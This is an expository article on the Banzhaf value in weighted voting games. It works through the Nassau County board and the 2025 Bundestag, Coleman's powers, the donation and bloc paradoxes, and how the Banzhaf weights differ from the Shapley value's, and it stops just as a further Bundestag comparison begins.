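# The Banzhaf value in weighted voting games: equal weighting of coalitions and its axioms

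## Weighted voting, and why votes do not measure influence

In weighted voting, the members of a body cast different numbers of votes, and a proposal passes when the votes for it reach a fixed total. Shareholders vote this way, and so do the governors of the International Monetary Fund. The Banzhaf value starts from the observation that a member's share of the votes can be a very poor guide to the member's influence. It measures that influence by averaging what the member would add by joining each possible group of the other members, with every group counting equally. The idea belongs to cooperative game theory, the mathematics of what groups of players can achieve together, and to the study of voting power in political science.

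The standard example is the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York, which the lawyer John F. Banzhaf III analysed in his 1965 law review article "Weighted Voting Doesn't Work". Six supervisors represented five municipalities, the largest of which, the Town of Hempstead, had two. In the usual telling, the Hempstead supervisors had 9 votes each, North Hempstead had 7, Oyster Bay 3, and Glen Cove and Long Beach 1 each. A proposal needed 16 of the 30 votes. This game is written as [16; 9, 9, 7, 3, 1, 1].

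Any two of the three largest members together have at least 16 votes, which is enough to pass a proposal. One of them with all three small members has at most 9 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 14, which is not enough. A proposal therefore passes exactly when at least two of the three largest support it, and the votes of Oyster Bay, Glen Cove and Long Beach never change the result. Oyster Bay has a tenth of the votes but no influence, and North Hempstead, with 7 votes, has as much influence as a Hempstead supervisor with 9. According to course notes from Appalachian State University, Banzhaf claimed that the three largest districts shared all of the board's power equally.

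The gap between votes and influence can be even wider. Walther (1976), in *An Analysis of Weighted Voting Systems Using the Banzhaf Value*, gives the case [100; 99, 98, 2]. No voter can pass a motion alone, but any two can, so the voter with 2 votes has the same influence as the voter with 99.

### The quota the board actually used

Accounts of the Nassau board differ on the numbers. Teaching notes from the University of Alabama at Birmingham describe the 1964 board as [58; 31, 31, 28, 21, 2, 2]. The argument still holds, because any two of the three largest members together have at least 59 votes, and any one of them with the three smallest has at most 56.

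The quota is a more serious problem because, according to a later correction, Banzhaf misunderstood how the board voted. Hempstead's population entitled it to 24 of the board's 36 votes, but a cap limited its two supervisors to 18 between them. Nobody cast the other six votes, but they still counted towards the total, so a majority required 19 votes rather than 16.

The court records support this. In *Franklin v. Krause*, Justice Pittoni (1972) described the system in force from 1939, which gave one vote for every 10,000 inhabitants, with no fractions, and allowed no town or city more than half of the votes. A quota of 16 out of 30 is hard to reconcile with that cap, since Hempstead's 18 votes would have been 60 percent of the total and its two supervisors could have passed any measure by themselves. In *Franklin v. Mandeville*, Judge Gibson (1970) put Hempstead's share of the board's vote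 at 49.6 percent. Under the 1964 weights, Hempstead's 62 votes are 54 percent of the 115 that members could cast, but exactly 49.6 percent of 125. Ten lost votes therefore seem to have still counted toward the total in the 1960s, which would make the quota 63 rather than 58.

In [19; 9, 9, 7, 3, 1, 1], the two Hempstead supervisors together are one vote short, and any colleague can supply it. One Hempstead supervisor and North Hempstead have 16 votes and need Oyster Bay's 3, because the two small cities together have only 2. There are 32 ways to choose a group from any supervisor's five colleagues. By joining, each Hempstead supervisor turns 15 of those groups from losing to winning, North Hempstead and Oyster Bay turn 9 each, and Glen Cove and Long Beach turn 1 each. Every supervisor therefore had some influence, contrary to the most quoted part of Banzhaf's charge. His general point still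 holds, because 7 votes gave the same influence as 3. Textbooks have kept the quota of 16, which makes it easier to define terms.

### From the board to games

A weighted voting game [q; w1, ..., wn] has n voters, a number of votes wi for each voter i, and a quota q, the number of votes a proposal needs to pass. On the textbook board, n is 6 and q is 16. A coalition is any set of voters, including the empty set and the set N of all voters. Its members need no agreement with each other, so North Hempstead and Glen Cove form a coalition even if their supervisors never agreed on anything. The board's six voters form 64 coalitions, of which 32 reach the quota and win.

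A simple game keeps only the list of winning coalitions and discards the voters' weights. *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (2018) sets out the usual conditions: the coalition of all voters wins, the empty coalition loses, and a winning coalition still wins when more voters join it. The textbook board satisfies all of them. As a simple game, it is identical to [2; 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0], so any two of the first three voters can win and the other three have no influence, which is hard to see from the original weights.

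Nassau County is a less obvious example of two sets of weights that give the same game. After the courts rejected the old apportionment, the board adopted a new one in 1972, [71; 35, 35, 32, 23, 3, 2] for ordinary measures. Pittoni reports that the plaintiffs called it "only a warmed over version" of the old plan. If the old quota was indeed 63, they were right in an exact sense, because with members ranked by their votes, the same coalitions win in [71; 35, 35, 32, 23, 3, 2] as in [63; 31, 31, 28, 21, 2, 2]. The board would then have changed the quota and five of the six vote totals without changing the distribution of influence.

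Some simple games cannot be represented by weights. Suppose a legislature has two chambers of three members each, and a bill needs two votes in each chamber. Members 1 and 2 of both chambers can pass a bill, and so can members 1 and 3 of both. The same eight places can be regrouped into two new coalitions, one with the whole first chamber and member 1 of the second, the other with the whole second chamber and member 1 of the first. Neither can pass a bill, because each has only one vote in one of the chambers. But regrouping doesn't change the combined weight, so if the original coalitions both reached a quota, at least one of the new ones would too. Therefore no choice of weights reproduces this rule.

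Authors also differ on which quotas they allow. Walther assumes a quota above half of all votes, so that two coalitions with no member in common can never both win. A simple game does not have to meet this condition. Game theorists call rules that fail to meet it improper, but such rules have a few uses.

A cooperative game, which is more general still, is a function v that gives every coalition a number, called its worth, with v(empty set) = 0. The worth might be the profit a group of firms could make together. A simple game is the special case in which a winning coalition is worth 1 and a losing one 0. On the textbook board, the coalition of one Hempstead supervisor and North Hempstead is worth 1, and the coalition of the same supervisor with Oyster Bay, Glen Cove and Long Beach is worth 0.

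Voter i's marginal contribution to a coalition S is the change in worth when i joins it, v(S with i) minus v(S). North Hempstead's marginal contribution to a coalition of one Hempstead supervisor is 1. Its marginal contribution to a coalition of both Hempstead supervisors is 0, because they already win. Glen Cove's marginal contribution to every coalition is 0, which makes it a null player.

In a simple game, a coalition is a swing for a voter if it loses without the voter and wins with him, which makes his marginal contribution 1. For example, the coalition of one Hempstead supervisor and Oyster Bay is a swing for North Hempstead. Walther and *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* count each swing twice, once with the voter in the coalition and once with the voter outside it, so their totals are double those from counting only the losing coalitions. The proportions between voters are the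 same either way.

### Why simple games are not enough

Although voting rules are simple games, theorists also use the wider class of games because of the axioms, the general requirements by which they single out one measure of influence from all the possible ones. Several axioms refer to sums and multiples of games, and the sum of two simple games is generally not a simple game.

In the sum of two games, each coalition's worth is its worth in one game plus its worth in the other. Under Nassau County's 1972 plan, ordinary measures needed 71 votes, and measures for which the law required two thirds needed 92. The two Hempstead supervisors and Long Beach together had 73 votes, enough only for ordinary measures, so they are worth 1 in the sum of the two games. With Oyster Bay they had 105 votes, enough for both kinds, so that coalition is worth 2. The sum of two simple games is never simple,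 because the coalition of all voters wins in both and is therefore worth 2. Doubling a simple game also gives a game that is not simple, for the same reason.

Suppose an axiom requires a player's value in a sum of games to equal the total of his values in the separate games. A sum of simple games is never itself a simple game, so the axiom never applies when only simple games are considered, and it cannot rule out any way of assigning values to players.

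Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik ran into this difficulty early. In 1953 Shapley had defined a value for cooperative games as a player's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. In 1954 he and Shubik applied it to committees and asserted that any other way of assigning power would lead to logical inconsistency. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, a critical history of the field, call the assertion false. The proof behind it covers all cooperative games together and does not carry over to simple games, for the reason just given. Pradeep Dubey gave a correct proof for simple games in 1975, but with a replacement condition that Felsenthal and Machover do not find compelling as a requirement on voting power.

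### Origins and names

Concern about weighted votes predates the mathematics. Felsenthal and Machover trace it to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the Constitutional Convention of 1787, who feared that the large states would dominate the House of Representatives if each state's members voted as a bloc. Martin saw that power need not be proportional to weight and made a rough attempt to measure it. His complaint was unfounded in this case, because the Banzhaf value is almost exactly proportional to the votes in the House he imagined, [33; 10, 8, 8, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 1, 1]. Votes can therefore be a good guide to influence, but checking whether they are requires a calculation.

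Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, gave the first scientific treatment of voting power in 1946, with the new United Nations in mind. He supposed that all the other voters vote at random and measured a voter's power by how far the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. Glen Cove's supervisor on the textbook board would be on the winning side exactly half the time, and so has zero power by this measure. Felsenthal and Machover find, however, that Penrose's name was almost absent from the mainstream literature until the late 1990s.

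Banzhaf came to the subject from the law. In the early 1960s the US Supreme Court required each person's vote to count as nearly equally as possible, and some local governments hoped to comply by giving weighted votes to the representatives of districts with unequal populations. Banzhaf assessed weighted voting by counting the voting combinations in which a legislator could change the outcome by changing his vote. In 1965 he used the raw count, mainly to compare one legislator with another. By 1968 he described voting power as the fraction of all combinations in which a voter could change the outcome, a measure Penrose had already reached in a short book of 1952.

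In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman, apparently unaware of Banzhaf's work, developed closely related measures from a different argument. He objected to treating power as a share of winnings, because a legislature usually has no winnings to divide; it decides whether to act, and the consequences affect everyone. He therefore measured a member's power to prevent action separately from the power to initiate it. If either measure is rescaled so that the members' figures add up to 1, the result is the same as rescaling Banzhaf's. Felsenthal and Machover think this coincidence did some harm, because it led readers to assume that Coleman had merely repeated Banzhaf and to overlook the information lost in rescaling.

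Guillermo Owen extended the Banzhaf measure from simple games to all cooperative games in 1975. Four years later, Dubey and Shapley (1979) made the first systematic study of it in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, deriving the measure from axioms and examining how it behaves as the number of small voters grows without limit. They also identified formally equivalent theories in fields from sociology to electrical engineering, partly to keep people from doing the same mathematics twice. In electrical engineering, for example, a switch that turns on when the weighted sum of its active inputs reaches a threshold has the same mathematical structure as a weighted voting game. In political science, Douglas Rae had asked in 1969 how often a voter agrees with the outcome, and Dubey and Shapley recognised his measure as "nothing but the Banzhaf index in disguise".

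This history explains why the measure has several names. "Banzhaf–Coleman index" and "Penrose–Banzhaf index" refer to the same family of measures, and the survey chapter *Voting Power* uses the second. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), which studies the International Monetary Fund, uses "Banzhaf index" and credits all three men. Authors tend to say "index" for voting and "value" for cooperative games in general.

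The rescaling, introduced by Banzhaf's followers rather than Banzhaf, causes further confusion. In game theory, "Banzhaf value" normally means the average marginal contribution, and "normalised Banzhaf index" means the version whose figures add up to 1. Some older work uses the terms differently. Walther, for example, calls the normalised index the Banzhaf value.

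## How the Banzhaf value is calculated

For voter i in a game v with n voters, the average marginal contribution that defines the Banzhaf value is

B_i = (1 / 2^(n−1)) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. There are 2^(n−1) of these, because each of the other n − 1 voters can be either in S or out of it. In a simple game the sum is the number of i's swings, and the value is the proportion of coalitions that are swings for i. On the textbook Nassau board, each of the three largest members has 16 swings among 32 coalitions, so each has a value of 1/2.

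In a weighted voting game, the members of a swing for voter i must together have at least q − wi votes and at most q − 1. *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete* (Kaczmarek and Rothe, 2025) works through the game [8; 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3] for one of the voters with 2 votes. Of the 32 coalitions of the other voters, 8 have the 6 or 7 votes needed for a swing, so the value is 8/32, or 1/4. If a voter with 3 votes leaves and the quota stays at 8, only 3 of the remaining 16 coalitions are swings and the value falls to 3/16. If another voter with 2 votes leaves instead, 4 of 16 are swings and the value is still 1/4.

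### The Bundestag elected in 2025

The Banzhaf values for the German parliament elected in February 2025 can be calculated by hand if each party votes as a bloc. Pitz and Ferraz (2026), in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, give the seats as 208 for the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), 152 for the far-right AfD, 120 for the Social Democrats (SPD), 85 for the Greens and 64 for the Left. They leave out the one member of the SSW, a party of national minorities. The remaining parties have 629 seats, so a majority is 315 and the game is [315; 208, 152, 120, 85, 64].

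The other four parties form 16 coalitions that the CDU/CSU could join. A coalition is a swing for the CDU/CSU if it has between 107 and 314 seats. The empty coalition has no seats, so it is not a swing. Among single parties, the AfD and the SPD are swings, but the Greens and the Left are too small. All six pairs are swings, since even the AfD and the SPD together have only 272 seats. Of the four groups of three, AfD–SPD–Greens and AfD–SPD–Left already have majorities, which leaves two swings. All four parties together already have a majority with 421 seats. The CDU/CSU therefore has 2 + 6 + 2 = 10 swings.

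| Party | Seats | Seats in a swing | Swings | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 208 | 107–314 | AfD; SPD; AfD–SPD; AfD–Greens; AfD–Left; SPD–Greens; SPD–Left; Greens–Left; AfD–Greens–Left; SPD–Greens–Left | 10/16 |
| AfD | 152 | 163–314 | CDU/CSU; CDU/CSU–Greens; CDU/CSU–Left; SPD–Greens; SPD–Left; SPD–Greens–Left | 6/16 |
| SPD | 120 | 195–314 | CDU/CSU; CDU/CSU–Greens; CDU/CSU–Left; AfD–Greens; AfD–Left; AfD–Greens–Left | 6/16 |
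| Greens | 85 | 230–314 | CDU/CSU–Left; AfD–SPD | 2/16 |
| Left | 64 | 251–314 | CDU/CSU–Greens; AfD–SPD | 2/16 |

The AfD has 32 more seats than the SPD, and the Greens have 21 more than the Left, but the parties in each pair have the same value because one can replace the other in any coalition without changing whether it wins. The game can therefore be written with much smaller numbers, as [5; 3, 2, 2, 1, 1], and have the same winning coalitions. The SPD has only 1.4 times as many seats as the Greens but three times the value. The Shapley–Shubik index also gives the parties in each pair equal values, 0.233 for the AfD and the SPD and 0.067 for the Greens and the Left, according to Pitz and Ferraz.

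Leaving out the SSW does not change these results. With its one seat included, the Bundestag has 630 members and a majority is 316. Among coalitions of the other five parties, the largest losing one has 301 seats and the smallest winning one has 328, so the SSW can never turn a losing coalition into a winning one and is a null player. Including it would double both the number of coalitions and every other party's swings, so the values would stay the same.

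### The value as a probability

Suppose each of the other four parties tossed a fair coin to decide how to vote. All 16 possible sets of yes-voters would be equally likely, and 10 of them are swings for the CDU/CSU. The CDU/CSU would therefore have a 10/16 chance of deciding the result, that is, of the proposal passing if the party voted yes and failing if it voted no. In general, a voter's Banzhaf value is the chance that the voter decides the result when all the others vote by independent fair coin tosses. Whether a voter can decide the result depends only on how the others vote.

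Braham and Steffen (2002), in *Local Monotonicity of Voting Power*, point to Dennis Leech's result that voters may lean towards yes or no, as long as each voter's probability of voting yes is drawn independently from a distribution with mean one half. Before these probabilities are known, each voter is still equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others.

Banzhaf at first refused to interpret his count as a probability, writing in 1965 that he made no assumptions about the relative likelihood of the voting combinations. Felsenthal and Machover object that he then had no justification for weighting them equally. The objection seems right, because although the number of swings is a fact about the voting rule, counting a rare swing the same as a common one needs a reason. By 1966 Banzhaf was arguing that the combinations are equally significant because they are equally possible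 before anything is known about the voters, though whether real voters behave as if they were tossing fair coins is a separate question.

The value also gives the chance of ending up on the winning side. Let B be the voter's value, and suppose that he votes by a fair coin too. With probability B the others leave the decision to him, and he is certain to be on the winning side. With probability 1 − B the others have already settled the result, and his coin matches it half the time. His chance of being on the winning side is therefore

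B + (1 − B)/2 = (1 + B)/2.

This chance is 13/16 for the CDU/CSU, 11/16 each for the AfD and the SPD, and 9/16 each for the Greens and the Left. Penrose's 1946 measure is the excess of this chance over one half, so it equals B/2, a relation Felsenthal and Machover call Penrose's identity. Penrose never explained why he doubled the measure in his 1952 book, which made it equal to B.

The simple relation between deciding and winning depends on the assumption that voters toss independent fair coins. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes*, define both chances for any probability distribution over votes and show that they can move in opposite directions. Suppose three voters use majority rule. With probability 9/16 voters 1 and 3 vote yes and voter 2 votes no, and each of the other seven combinations has probability 1/16. Voter 1 is on the winning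 side with probability 7/8 and decides with probability 3/4. If voter 2 instead always copies voter 1, while voters 1 and 3 vote as before, voter 1 always wins because his vote and the copy form a majority, but his chance of deciding falls to 1/4. Laruelle and Valenciano treat voter 2's copied vote as fixed, so voter 1 decides only when voters 2 and 3 disagree. A voter would welcome such a follower, and Laruelle and Valenciano suggest that voters may care more about success than about deciding. With independent fair coins, both chances rank voters the same way, because the chance of winning, (1 + B)/2, rises whenever B does.

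### Why the values need not add up to 1

The five values in the Bundestag add up to 26/16, or 1.625. The sum need not be 1, because more than one party can be able to change the result of the same vote. If the CDU/CSU, the Greens and the Left vote yes and the others no, the proposal passes with 357 votes, and any of the three could defeat it by switching. If all five vote yes, no party could defeat it alone. The sum is the average number of parties that could reverse the result by changing only their own vote, when all five decide their votes by tossing a fair coin.

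The sum of the values can also be far below 1. In a unanimity game of n voters, where a proposal needs every vote, each voter has a single swing, the coalition of all the others. Each voter's value is therefore 1/2^(n−1), and the sum is n/2^(n−1). The sum is 1 for two voters and 3/4 for three, and it shrinks rapidly as more voters are added.

Machover (2000), in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, compares unanimity with simple majority in a body of seven. Under unanimity each voter has a value of 1/64. Under majority rule a voter decides the outcome when the other six split three against three, which happens in 20 of 64 cases, so each voter has a value of 5/16. The seven voters' values sum to 7/64 under unanimity and 35/16 under majority rule. Members within each body have equal power, but a member of the majority body has twenty times as much influence on its decisions as a member of the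 unanimity body has.

The normalised Banzhaf index removes this difference by dividing each voter's value by the sum of all the values or, equivalently, each voter's swings by the total number of swings. All seven voters then have an index of 1/7 under either rule. Machover compares this to two populations with the same distribution of wealth, one much richer than the other. He treats the value as basic and the index as derived from it.

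In the Bundestag the total is 26 swings, so the index is 10/26 (about 0.385) for the CDU/CSU, 6/26 (0.231) each for the AfD and the SPD, and 2/26 (0.077) each for the Greens and the Left. The proportions between the parties are unchanged, so the index can still be used to compare parties within this parliament. But 0.385 is the CDU/CSU's share of all the swings and no longer a probability in the coin-flip model. Braham and Steffen find no intuitive justification for requiring a measure of voting power to add up to 1, and they note that the requirement distorts the measure's interpretation as a probability. Dubey and Shapley warned in 1979 that the usual rescaling is "not as innocent as it seems", and preferred to work with the unrescaled value. Felsenthal and Machover call the warning a major understatement and say that most users of the index ignored it.

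### Coleman's powers to prevent and to initiate

Coleman's measure of a member's power to prevent action is the proportion of winning coalitions that would lose if the member left. His measure of the power to initiate action is the proportion of losing coalitions that would win if the member joined. His measure of the whole body's power to act is the proportion of all 2^n coalitions that win.

Under the 315-seat majority, Coleman's two measures are equal for every party. The total of 629 seats is odd, so whenever the parties split into two camps, exactly one has a majority, and half of the 32 coalitions therefore win. For example, the CDU/CSU can turn 10 of the 16 winning coalitions into losing ones by leaving, and 10 of the 16 losing coalitions into winning ones by joining.

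Amending the German constitution requires two thirds of the Bundestag's members, which is 420 votes, and the two powers differ under this rule. The game is [420; 208, 152, 120, 85, 64]. A coalition wins if it contains the CDU/CSU, the AfD and at least one other party, which gives seven winning coalitions. The CDU/CSU can also win without the AfD if all three smaller parties join it, and the AfD can win without the CDU/CSU if the same three join it, with 421 votes. There are therefore 9 winning coalitions and 23 losing ones.

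| Party | Swings | Power to prevent | Power to initiate | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 7 | 7/9 | 7/23 | 7/16 |
| AfD | 7 | 7/9 | 7/23 | 7/16 |
| SPD | 3 | 3/9 | 3/23 | 3/16 |
| Greens | 3 | 3/9 | 3/23 | 3/16 |
| Left | 3 | 3/9 | 3/23 | 3/16 |

The higher quota changes which parties have equal Banzhaf values. The AfD now has the same value as the CDU/CSU, and the Left has the same value as the SPD, with barely half the SPD's seats. Every party is also much better at blocking an amendment than at getting one through.

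The Banzhaf value is the harmonic mean of Coleman's two powers, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. Let s be a voter's number of swings and W the number of winning coalitions. Each swing is a losing coalition S that wins if the voter joins, and adding the voter to S gives a winning coalition that loses if he leaves. His power to prevent is therefore s/W and his power to initiate is s/(2^n − W). The reciprocals, W/s and (2^n − W)/s, average 2^(n−1)/s, so the harmonic mean is s/2^(n−1), the Banzhaf value. For the CDU/CSU the reciprocals are 9/7 and 23/7, which average 16/7, so its Banzhaf value is 7/16. A null player has no swings, so all three measures are zero.

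The coin-flip model gives a second way to combine these two powers. In this model, the power to prevent is the chance that the voter is decisive given that the proposal passes, and the power to initiate is the same chance given that it fails. Multiplying each power by the probability of its outcome and adding the results gives the voter's overall chance of being decisive, which is the Banzhaf value: (9/32) × (7/9) + (23/32) × (7/23) = 14/32. Felsenthal and Machover find it puzzling that Coleman never took this step.

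Coleman's measures contain information that the Banzhaf values alone don't. For example, if two voters have one vote each, the game is [2; 1, 1] when both must agree to pass a proposal and [1; 1, 1] when either can pass one alone. Each voter has a Banzhaf value of 1/2 in both games. But in [2; 1, 1] each voter's power to prevent is 1 and power to initiate is 1/3, while in [1; 1, 1] these figures are reversed. The Banzhaf value and the body's power to act together determine both of Coleman's measures.

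In the seven-member body under unanimity, a voter's power to prevent is 1 and his power to initiate is only 1/127. Machover observes that a voter who expects to agree with the others about half the time will prefer majority rule, where he decides the outcome far more often. One who expects to oppose them, a case Machover calls "the Thatcher-in-Europe syndrome", will prefer unanimity, which gives him a veto. The Banzhaf value is higher under majority rule because it averages over both outcomes.

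### Giving votes away and gaining a larger share

Rescaling makes it misleading to compare a voter's index under two different rules. In the game [8; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1], the first voter can win with the second voter or with all three small voters. He has 9 swings, the second voter has 7 and each small voter has 1, for a total of 19. His value is 9/16 and his normalised index is 9/19, or about 0.474.

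Suppose the first voter now gives one vote to the second, so the game becomes [8; 4, 4, 1, 1, 1]. A coalition now needs both large voters to win, and the small voters no longer matter. The first voter loses one swing because he can no longer win with only the small voters, so his value drops to 8/16. The second voter also has 8 swings and the rest have none, which brings the total down to 16. The first voter has less influence than before, but his index rises to 1/2 because the total number of swings fell by a larger proportion than his own.

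Political scientists call this the donation paradox. Laruelle and Valenciano prove that the value itself can never produce it. Suppose voter i gives some votes to voter j and the quota stays the same. Consider a coalition of the others that doesn't contain j. It has the same number of votes as before, but i now adds fewer, so i can turn it from losing to winning only if he could before the gift. If the coalition contains j, its total with i included is unchanged, because the votes have only moved between members. Without i, however, it now has more votes and may already win. In both cases, every swing i has after the gift is one he had before, so his chance of deciding can't rise, however likely each coalition is.

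The normalised index can also fall when a voter takes over somebody else's votes. In [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], the first voter has 33 swings out of 64 coalitions, and all voters together have 69 swings. If he takes over the vote of one of the small voters, the game becomes [11; 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1]. He then has 17 swings out of 32 coalitions, and the total is 36. His value rises from 33/64 to 34/64, but his index falls from 0.478 to 0.472. This is called the bloc paradox, and Laruelle and Valenciano prove that it cannot occur with the value either.

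Felsenthal and Machover named both paradoxes in 1995, in *Postulates and Paradoxes of Relative Voting Power*. They considered most of the other paradoxes in the literature weak, but regarded these two as crippling, along with the paradox of weighted voting, in which a voter with more votes has less power than one with fewer. The normalised Banzhaf index avoids only the last of these, while the Shapley–Shubik index avoids all three. They concluded that the normalised index "must, at best, be regarded as seriously flawed" (quoted in Holler and Napel, 2004, *Monotonicity of Power and Power Measures*).

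Felsenthal and Machover later changed their diagnosis. Machover regretted that their 1995 paper had confused power as influence over decisions with power as an expected share of a prize. It makes sense to ask what fraction of a fixed prize each voter can expect to win. But influence has no fixed total, so a voter can have a larger fraction of it without having more influence. In their later history of the subject, they therefore attribute the error to the common practice of ranking two rules by a voter's normalised index. They give an example in which the index is misleading in the opposite direction. In [3; 1, 1, 1, 0], the first voter has a value of 1/4 and an index of 1/3. When the fourth voter's weight increases to 1, giving [3; 1, 1, 1, 1], the first voter's value rises to 3/8 but his index falls to 1/4.

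Holler and Napel are less troubled by paradoxes in general. They argue that power may not increase with votes once alliances, ideology and bargaining come into play, and that a measure that could never show this would be of little use. If a measure only had to agree with the weights, one could use the weights themselves. This is a reasonable defence of some indices, but it does little to justify the normalised Banzhaf index in the donation example. The rules and the coin-flip assumption are the same before and after the gift, and the first voter can decide in strictly fewer situations afterwards. The first voter's index rises from 9/19 to 1/2 only because the number of those situations is divided by a smaller total.

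### When several weights change at once

Real reforms usually change many members' votes at once, and a member can then lose votes but gain influence. Fischer and Schotter (1978) give a three-voter example in *The inevitability of the "paradox of redistribution"*. In [70; 55, 35, 10], the first two voters need each other to win and the third is a null player. In [70; 50, 25, 25], the first voter has 5 fewer votes but can win with either of the others, because the second voter has lost votes to the third. His normalised index rises from 1/2 to 3/5. His value also rises, from 1/2 to 3/4, so the gain is not an effect of rescaling. Laruelle and Valenciano report that Felsenthal and Machover do not count such cases as paradoxical, since the other transfers can explain the gain.

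Fischer and Schotter's main result is that in any body of six or more voters, whatever the weights and the quota, some redistribution gives a voter fewer votes and a higher normalised Banzhaf index. The threshold is seven voters for the Shapley–Shubik index, and four for either index under simple majority rule. In the proof for six voters, the weakest voter's index is at most 1/6, since the six indices add up to 1. The remaining votes can always be redistributed among the others so that a coalition wins exactly when it contains one large voter and the weak voter, a particular colleague, or both. The weak voter then has an index of 1/5, however few votes he has.

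This proof relies on the indices adding up to 1, and some of its paradoxes disappear when the figures are not rescaled. For example, if six voters have 10 votes each and the quota is 40, each has an index of 1/6 and a value of 5/16. If the votes are redistributed as in the proof, to [40; 4, 36, 17, 1, 1, 1], the first voter loses 6 votes. His index rises to 1/5, but his value falls to 1/4, so he has less influence, as one would expect.

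To find out how common the paradox is, Fischer and Schotter drew pairs of vote distributions at random and checked whether any voter had gained power while losing votes, or the reverse. With three voters and simple majority rule, they calculated a probability of exactly 1/16 and found 617 cases in 10,000 trials. With six voters, the frequency was about 30 percent. These frequencies don't predict how often the paradox would occur in an actual institution, because two independent random distributions usually differ far more than the votes before and after a real reform. They are also based on the normalised index, so they include both real gains in influence and gains only in a voter's share of total power.

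The same uncertainty affects their most striking practical case, a study by Jacob Dreyer and Schotter of a proposed change to the votes in the International Monetary Fund. The study found that 38 countries would lose voting weight but gain power on the normalised index. The proposal also raised the required majority from 80 to 85 percent. Fischer and Schotter correctly stress that the paradox can occur without a change of quota, but the comparison is still between shares of two different totals. Only the unrescaled values would show how many of the 38 countries would have decided more votes than before.

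In the original Council of the European Economic Community, Luxembourg had 1 vote out of 17 and the quota was 12. Every other member had an even number of votes, so Luxembourg's vote could never turn a losing coalition into a winning one. After Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, Luxembourg had a smaller share of the votes, 2 out of 58, and the quota was 41. But the four largest members together had 40 votes, so adding Luxembourg would make them a winning coalition. Luxembourg's Banzhaf value therefore rose from zero to a positive number, a change that rescaling cannot produce.

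Fischer and Schotter warned organisations planning to reallocate votes that the result may be the opposite of what they intend. The warning applies to the Banzhaf value as well as the index, since the first voter in their three-voter example does gain influence. To find out whether a member gains or loses from a reform, a planner should compare that member's Banzhaf values before and after it, and use the normalised index only to compare members under a single rule.

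## How its weights differ from the Shapley value's

The Shapley value, like the Banzhaf value, is a weighted average of a voter's marginal contributions to the coalitions of the others. The two differ only in the weights. For voter i in a game with n voters,

Banzhaf value = Σ 1/2^(n−1) × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

Shapley value = Σ s!(n−s−1)!/n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

Both sums run over every coalition S that does not contain i. S has s voters, and s! is the number of orders in which they can line up, with 0! = 1.

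The Shapley weights come from assuming that voters join a coalition one at a time, with all n! orders equally likely. Voter i joins coalition S when the s members of S come before i and the remaining n − s − 1 voters come after. Both groups can be in any order, so this happens in s!(n−s−1)! of the n! orders. In a simple game, every order has exactly one voter, called the pivot, who turns the growing coalition from losing to winning. A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the proportion of orders in which that voter is the pivot, so the indices always add up to 1. This property, called efficiency, is the axiom that separates the Shapley value from the Banzhaf value.

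Voter i could join (n−1)!/(s!(n−s−1)!) coalitions of s voters. Multiplying this number by the Shapley weight of each coalition gives 1/n for every s, so all coalition sizes have the same total weight. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2016) describes the Shapley value as picking a size, with all sizes equally likely, and then picking a coalition of that size. The Banzhaf value picks directly from all coalitions with equal probability, so middle sizes have more total weight because they contain more coalitions. With five voters, the weights are as follows.

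| Voters in S | Number of coalitions | Banzhaf weight of each | Banzhaf weight of the size | Shapley weight of each | Shapley weight of the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 4/16 | 1/20 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 6/16 | 1/30 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 4/16 | 1/20 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

In a game with five voters, the Shapley value gives a voter's swing six times as much weight when the voter joins all four others as when the voter joins two of them, while the Banzhaf value weights both swings equally.

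### Three small comparisons

In [3; 2, 1, 1], the first voter has a veto but needs one of the others to win. His swings are the coalitions containing the second voter, the third voter, or both. The second and third voters each have one swing, the coalition containing only the first voter. The Banzhaf value gives each of the four coalitions of the other voters a weight of 1/4, so the three voters' values are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The Shapley weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single voter and 1/3 for the pair. The first voter's Shapley–Shubik index is therefore 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3, and the other two have 1/6 each. Counting orders also gives 2/3 for the first voter, because he is the pivot in the four of six orders where he does not come first.

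The first voter's Shapley–Shubik index is lower than his Banzhaf value but higher than his normalised Banzhaf index, which is 3/5. Whether the Shapley value gives him a higher figure therefore depends on whether the Banzhaf value is normalised.

In the unanimity game on T, where T has t members, each member's Banzhaf value is 1/2^(t−1), whether or not T is the whole body. Each member's Shapley value is 1/t, the chance of coming last among the t members in a random order and so being the pivot. The two values are equal when t is 1 or 2, but the Banzhaf value falls much faster as t grows. With ten members, it is 1/512, while the Shapley value is 1/10. Voters outside T are null players, so both values are zero for them. The normalised Banzhaf index of each member of T is also 1/t, so normalising removes the difference.

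In *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, Feys (2026) uses unanimity games to measure how far other values lie from the Shapley value and how much of that distance comes from mixing in an equal split among all the players. With four players, the equal split accounts for about 99.6 percent of the distance for the solidarity value, which averages marginal contributions within each coalition, but about 1 percent for the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf percentage is low because, in the larger unanimity games, the Banzhaf value gives members less than the Shapley value does but still gives outsiders nothing, while an equal split would give them a share.

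The two indices differ less in the Bundestag, where a majority is 315 seats. We can compare the indices by sorting each party's swings by the number of parties in them.

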